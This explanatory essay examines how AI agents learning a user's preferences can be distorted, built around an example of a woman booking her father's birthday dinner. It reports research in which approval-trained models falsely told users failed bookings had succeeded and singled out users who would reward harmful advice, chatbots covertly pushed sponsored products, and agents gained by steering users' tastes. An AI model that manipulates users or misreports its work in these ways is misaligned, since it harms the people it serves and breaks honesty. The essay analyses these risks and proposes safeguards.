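Some people want help sticking to a savings plan. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered customers of a bank in the Philippines a savings account that stayed locked until a date or an amount the customer chose. The account paid no extra interest, yet 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among customers who received the offer than in a comparison group. But most customers turned the account down, so an agent shouldn't assume that everyone wants to be held to an earlier plan.

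For the dinner, the woman might write, "If I try to cancel my friend's place late at night, wait until morning and ask me again." This instruction lets the agent delay without deciding what is good for her. It also fits the evidence on moods better than a permanent ban on canceling, because the feeling may pass after a night's sleep.

The agent shouldn't always follow her earlier instruction. She wrote it while calm, and calm people can misjudge what they will want when they are upset. She may also have learned something since. If her father has just told her that he can't face that room again, she is distressed but also has a good reason to cancel. Before holding her to the rule, the agent should ask whether anything has happened, and let her override the rule if something has.

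The rule also needs to cover deadlines. If free cancellation ends at midnight and the agent waits until morning to ask her, she can no longer cancel for free. The agent should tell her about the deadline before midnight and let her choose.

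## Manipulation of what the agent learns

A rule about late-night cancellations protects the woman only if the agent tells her the real deadline and records her answer as she gave it. Some agents have a reason to misstate the deadline or alter her answer, because their training rewards them for changing what people want. Restaurants and booking platforms can profit from influencing her agent, and she may sometimes mislead it herself.

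### When changing someone's taste pays

Most methods for training AI systems assume that the user's preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, the score for an action is

R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′),

where *s* is the situation, *a* is what the agent does, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the situation. The same dinner can therefore earn a different score depending on what the agent did beforehand.

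Suppose an agent books a monthly dinner for the woman. If it picks the quiet restaurants she likes now, she gives each visit a 6. If it instead steers her towards loud, fashionable ones, she gives the first visit a 3, then grows to like them and gives every later visit a 9. By her original tastes, those later visits would score only 4.

| Visits | Quiet restaurants | Loud ones, as she scores them at the time | Loud ones, by her original tastes |
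|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 | 11 |
| 10 | 60 | 84 | 39 |

An agent that maximises the total of her scores will steer her if it plans at least three visits ahead. It can do this without intending to manipulate her, because changing her taste is one way to raise the total. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases where a change in preferences is permanent, an agent that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the average score afterwards can beat the best average without it.

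The numbers don't show whether the change harms the person. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a man hates the first conspiracy theory an AI system shows him (−100), becomes a believer and then enjoys each later one (+100). Most people would call that manipulation. But similar numbers could describe an agent that persuades a reluctant diner to try Georgian food, which she then loves for the rest of her life.

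### Whose preferences should count

The agent's designers have to decide which version of the person should judge whether the agent did well. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards steering if later scores repay the cost |
| The person's at the end | Rewards steering even more, since earlier objections don't count |
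| The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and can still change the person |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping the person improve on them, and can still change the person |
| The person's at each moment, if the agent leaves their development alone | May permit very little |
| The person's at the present step only | Can still reward quick manipulation, and makes the agent less capable |
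| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Every set the person could come to have | May permit only doing nothing |

Surprisingly, judging by the person's initial preferences doesn't remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition urges him to write. Living as a poet changes his preferences and he comes to hate it, but the assistant keeps urging him to write.

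The last rule in the table lets the agent act only if none of the person's possible selves would be worse off than with no agent. Getting the woman a discount at a restaurant she would have booked anyway should satisfy this rule, since all her possible selves presumably like saving money. Suggesting somewhere new may violate it, because one possible self would rather she had never gone.

The eight answers fail for related reasons. An agent that counts later preferences has a reason to shape them, while one that doesn't may ignore a genuine change of mind. If an action must satisfy every possible preference, any one of them can rule it out. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any rule will be right in every case, but point out that people help one another acceptably without one.

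Developers choose among these answers even if they never discuss them. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), methods that infer preferences from demonstrations favour a person's early preferences. Training on ratings given after an interaction favours later ones, and recommender systems favour whatever engages people at the time.

### Planning less far ahead

An obvious remedy is to stop the agent from planning three visits ahead. An agent that considers only the next dinner will choose a quiet restaurant, because 6 is higher than 3. A shorter horizon also rules out any influence that takes several steps.

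But an agent with a short horizon can also miss the later harm its influence does. Suppose each dinner is worth 6 to her if the agent describes it honestly. An exaggerated description raises tonight's dinner to 8, but it disappoints her and lowers later visits to 4. An agent that plans one visit ahead will exaggerate. Over three visits, exaggeration totals 16 and honesty totals 18, so an agent that plans three visits ahead will be honest. Carroll and colleagues compare this to clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. No single horizon removes both kinds of influence, and an agent with a short horizon is also not much use for tasks like planning next month's party.

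### Assistants told to sell

The model shows when an agent would gain by changing what people want, but not how easily it could do so. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a book from a real catalogue to receive. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. Five AI models were used as the chatbot, and the results did not differ significantly between them.

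| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

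Participants named the books they thought the chatbot was promoting. The detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22% of participants noticed any bias. Labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by less than 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. About a third kept it, whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had used a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point among those who had used the search engine. Most people who had kept a book therefore still chose to keep it after learning how the chatbot had influenced them.

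That comes close to passing the rough check for manipulation, but the chatbot may either have helped readers find books they really wanted or have created a liking that survived the explanation. Most of them also cared little about the choice, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar to the book. Persuading someone to switch novels is probably much easier than persuading her to move her father's birthday.

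### Assistants told to advise

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no clear effect of advice on a decision about money. Participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT gave the charity an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the evidence against an effect is fairly weak, and a larger study might show that the £4.60 gap between ChatGPT and no advice is real.

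People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also endorsed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave the charity everything in all 20 attempts, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70.

An adviser that agrees with everybody may leave the average donation unchanged. That would be some evidence that it isn't steering people in one direction, but not that it learns their preferences accurately, because its agreement could make people surer of a first thought they would otherwise have reconsidered. If the woman opens with "I suppose I should go for the cheaper one", an agreeable agent may help her talk herself into it.

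The most important difference between the two studies is probably the chatbots' instructions. Salvi and colleagues told theirs to promote particular books, while Maier and colleagues asked theirs only for advice. Participants in the Maier study had also stated a preference before the conversation, which may have made them harder to persuade.

### Models trained on approval

Training an assistant to win users' approval can make it manipulative, even if the developer didn't ask for that. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes small language models trained to win approval from simulated users. In one test, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error. The model learned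 to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage them from traveling by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

In the second tactic, the agent hides a failure by shifting the person's preferences. If the agent can't get a table at the friend's restaurant, it might ask the woman whether her father would find the room too sad. She may decide against the restaurant, thank the agent for its tact and give it a high rating.

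Williams and colleagues also varied how many users would reward harmful advice. Even when only 2% of users would, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. An average satisfaction score, or a test on typical users, could easily miss this difference.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce false confirmations, but not how often deployed assistants behave this way, because the researchers simulated the users and designed their feedback to be exploitable. An agent's operator can prevent false confirmations by having the restaurant confirm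 the booking directly to the user.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

An agent can also distort what it learns just by showing the person its own guess. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues describe an experiment in which 206 people watched the same television episode and rated it from 1 to 5. Some saw a made-up prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5, and others saw none. The researchers concluded from this and two further experiments that predictions significantly influence ratings, even when people rate a programme right after watching it.

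A later article, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), reports that the effect grew in proportion to the distortion in the prediction. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just repeating the last number they saw. A trusted agent may therefore distort ratings more than one that people doubt.

Anchoring also makes the agent look more accurate than it is. Suppose the woman would rate a restaurant 3.5 on her own, but the agent predicts 4.5 and her rating moves a fifth of the way towards that, to 3.7. The agent's apparent error falls from 1 point to 0.8, and the agent stores the 3.7 as evidence for its next prediction.

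Ratings are difficult to correct after a displayed prediction has anchored them. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tested an algorithm for this and found it very problematic, probably because anchoring varies across people and items. Some ways of displaying predictions caused less anchoring than others. The simplest protection is for the agent to collect the rating before showing a prediction.

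Some distortion remains even when the prediction is hidden. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) notes that people rate things they chose to watch because they expected to like them. If the agent only offers the woman loud restaurants, it can learn from her ratings which loud restaurants she prefers, but little about quiet ones.

### Influence aimed at the agent

Sellers can affect what the woman buys by influencing her agent. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models by having them choose between pairs of products in an online shop, with messages such as "This product is a best seller!" added to one product in a pair. The paper calls these messages *nudges*, which are changes in presentation that influence a choice without removing any options.

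| Chooser | Effect of a nudge, ordinary pairs | Effect of a nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.9 points | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 points | 55.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 points | 53.3 points |
| o3 | 7.7 points | 48.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 points | 9.7 points |

The figures show how many percentage points a nudge added to the chance of choosing a product. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were much more sensitive than people. The results for customer ratings fit that conclusion, since a higher rating added more than 30 points for most models and 5 for people. The results for nudges are less clear. People saw only ordinary pairs, and nine of the 17 models responded to nudges on those pairs less than people did. The human figures also come from only 30 participants.

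Sensitivity can also be appropriate. If two products have the same rating, an agent that nearly always picks the cheaper one may be doing what its user wants. Two of the ten messages offered free shipping or a second item free, which should matter to a buyer. An unsupported "best seller" message and position on the page are worse reasons to choose a product. The smallest model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series was 89 points more likely to choose whichever product appeared first.

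A further test on six models added a one-sentence description of the user. The description tended to make one attribute decisive rather than just give it more weight. When told that "the user is on a tight budget", the agent chose mainly on price and mostly ignored the other attributes. When told that the user highly valued expert recommendations, it almost always followed the expert endorsement.

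This creates two problems for the birthday booking. If the woman says she would like to keep the cost reasonable, the agent may treat price as decisive when she meant it as one consideration among several. And a restaurant that guesses her profile mentions personal recommendations can add a recommendation to its page. The experiment also suggests a partial defence, since telling agents that the user distrusted experts nearly eliminated the effect of the nudges, though the agents then relied on price and ratings.

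Newer work finds similar weaknesses. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models almost always recommended established brands when products were otherwise identical, but the preference disappeared when the products differed at all in quality. A little-known restaurant may therefore need to give agents information that distinguishes it, even if locals already know why they go there. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research in which buying agents overspent when negotiating with selling agents.

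A seller also gains more from a trick that works on an agent than from one that works on a person. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) points out that agents running on the same model share the same biases, whereas people's biases vary, so one well-worded listing can influence every user of that model. The paper cites a simulated marketplace in which agents favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that answering quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

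The same paper argues that platforms and sellers can jointly exploit such biases without agreeing to. A platform may find by trial and error that ranking the highest bidders first raises its revenue. Sellers may find that certain phrases win more sales. Neither needs to know that the phrases and the ranking work by misleading the buyer's agent.

### A duty of loyalty

The company that runs the agent may also want it to favour certain sellers. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), gives the example of Amazon, whose shopping agent can buy from other companies' websites. Amazon has an incentive to keep shoppers in its app and to favour its advertising partners, and shoppers don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists other hidden aims that an assistant might serve,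 including making users dependent and collecting more of their data.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that developers and the companies that deploy agents should owe users a legal *duty of loyalty*, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. It would have four parts:

- They must disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent.
- They must not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
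- They must use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- They must get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect courts to extend existing agency law this far, so legislators or regulators would have to create the duty. They mention the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026. It would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment.

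They argue that disclosure alone isn't enough, since a user can't see the options the agent rejected. The book experiment supports them, because labels barely reduced the chatbot's influence. Private lawsuits wouldn't solve the problem either. If the agent books a restaurant that pays it a commission, the woman may never find out, and her loss would be too small to sue over.

One objection is that loyalty to users could conflict with the duties companies already owe their shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and finance companies manage both duties. They would start with those sectors and apply the duty of loyalty only to tasks that the user delegates. These limits make the proposal more practical, but a birthday dinner would probably not be covered at first.

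A harder objection is that a duty to serve the user's interests is difficult to enforce when nobody can say exactly what those interests are. If the woman values her friend at $600 under one question and $300 under another, an agent could defend either booking. But a court could still examine the agent's reasons. An agent that asked the question most favourable to its commercial partner would be disloyal even if she answered sincerely.

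Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* proposes building loyalty into the whole organisation around the agent, including its governance, data handling, instructions, communication with other agents, and payments. A trustworthy operator would be responsible for all of these. Consumer Reports accepts that current agents still need human oversight. It is developing such agents itself, so it has some stake in the idea that a non-profit operator would be more loyal.

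Neither proposal fully addresses the steering that can result from training. Carroll and colleagues point out that even a system designed only for its users' welfare may learn to influence them in undesirable ways. A company that refuses every commission could still train its agent on monthly satisfaction scores, and the agent could learn to raise those scores by steering users.

### When the principal misstates a preference

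A misinformed agent will book the woman a worse dinner, so she normally has good reason to tell her agent the truth, though she may also have reasons not to.

A person might misstate her preferences to the agent as a way to bargain. If she would pay her friend up to $1,700 but fears that the agent will reveal her limit, she may tell it $1,500. The agent will then turn down an offer of $1,600 that she would have accepted. She might also say that price doesn't matter because she wants to look good to her brother, who can read the conversation. Or she might falsely say that she hates dessert because she wants the agent to help her avoid it.

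The agent can remove some of these reasons. It can keep her true limit private and ask separately what it should offer first. It can let her answer without her brother seeing. It can also record "don't offer dessert" as a commitment instead of a dislike, because if it recorded a dislike, it might later cancel the birthday cake.

Economists have also designed *incentive-compatible* procedures, in which people do best by reporting their true preferences. The random draws in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment have this purpose, since any choice might be the one that counts. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a well-known procedure for eliciting prices.

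Suppose the friend and the memory are worth $500 to the woman, after allowing for the worse room. The agent's operator offers her a voucher that covers the extra cost of her friend's restaurant. She states the most she would pay for it, and a computer then draws a price at random between $0 and $1,000. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy the voucher at that price. Otherwise, the party goes to the stranger's restaurant.

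| She states | Average gain |
|---|---|
| $300 | $105 |
| $500 (the truth) | $125 |
| $700 | $105 |

Her figure affects whether she buys but not what she pays. If she states $300, she misses the voucher at prices between $300 and $500, where she would have gained $100 on average. If she states $700, she has to buy at prices between $500 and $700, where she loses $100 on average. Either mistake matters in a fifth of draws, so it costs her $20 on average.

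The procedure works well for something like a mug but poorly for her friend. She still has to name a price for him, which is offensive even if she has a reason to answer honestly. She must also let a random number decide where her father celebrates his seventieth birthday. If part of the value lies in choosing her friend, leaving the choice to a draw removes some of the value the procedure is supposed to measure.

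The calculation also assumes that she would rather pay less. If the money went to her friend, who is struggling to stay open, she might be happy to pay more than the dinner is worth to her. The operator would also have to fund the voucher, which at a price of $300 means paying the other $300 of her friend's higher bill.

A more basic problem is that the procedure rewards her for reporting a figure she already has, but she may only form one while answering. She could then answer honestly and still give a different figure the next day or in a different mood.

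### How each method can be bent

The ways of learning preferences differ in who can distort them, and in how easily anyone would notice.

| Method | An easy way to bend it | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from decision analysis | Choose the ranges, the list of attributes or the starting number | Read the weights, and ask again with other ranges |
| Past choices | Limit the options, or count the agent's own bookings as hers | Keep a record of what she saw and who chose |
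| Ratings of examples | Show a prediction first | Compare with ratings she gave without one |
| Written instructions | Suggest the wording, or treat one phrase as decisive | Keep her original text, and rerun the choice without the phrase |
| Interviews | Choose what to explain and in what order | Read the transcript, and have another interviewer ask |
| Spending limits and lists of forbidden acts | Describe an act so that the rule seems not to apply | Compare the list with what the agent did |
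| Predicted feelings | Ask at a moment that favours one answer | Ask on another day, and again after the event |

Interviews are probably the easiest source to manipulate without anyone noticing. An interviewer can adapt every sentence to the person, and most readers in the book experiment didn't notice even open persuasion. Instructions the person wrote before speaking to the agent are much harder for it to influence, although it can still misread them. Purchases the person made before having an agent are also much harder for it to influence, but advertisers may have influenced them.

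Decision analysis is also easy to manipulate, but the manipulation leaves more evidence. If an agent splits an attribute to favour one restaurant, she can see the extra entries. She may not realise how the split changes the total, so the agent should also show her the result without the split.

Repeating and rewording questions can reveal when an answer depends on how the question is asked, but not when a person's preferences are slowly shifting. To notice the shift, a user would have to compare her answers with ones from a year ago. Even then, she couldn't tell whether the agent caused the change, since her preferences might have changed anyway. An operator could find out by giving a randomly chosen group of users an agent that makes fewer suggestions, then comparing how their tastes develop with how other users' tastes do.

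*Independent checks* can expose bias that a single user would never see. If a fifth of suitable restaurants pay commission, one booking at a paying restaurant proves nothing, but if 61% of a thousand comparable bookings go to paying restaurants, the agent is probably biased. Regulators and auditors can collect those figures much more easily than a user can.

An auditor can also repeat a choice with the restaurants' order, badges or commissions swapped and see whether the booking changes. A diner checking her own booking could ask a second agent, preferably one that runs on a different model and has no stake in the result, because two agents with the same bias would make the same mistake.

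It takes less work to ask people what they think the agent is trying to do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) asked participants what an AI assistant had been trying to achieve, then revealed its hidden incentive. Such answers could alert an operator when the steering is clumsy, but the low detection scores in the book experiment suggest that people would miss a good deal of it.

The most useful thing for the agent to record is what it showed or told the person before she answered. A room rating of 4.2 is different evidence if she gave it after seeing a prediction of 4.5, and an agent that stores only the number can't tell the two cases apart later. The record should also include any commission, the options the agent left out, and whether she stated a preference before the agent made a suggestion.

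Such a record contains private remarks about her father and her friend, so she should be able to delete it, and the operator shouldn't use it for advertising. It would also be useless if the agent could rewrite it, so a separate system should save each entry before her answer arrives. That system should also let her give a copy to an auditor if she suspects that the agent has misled her.
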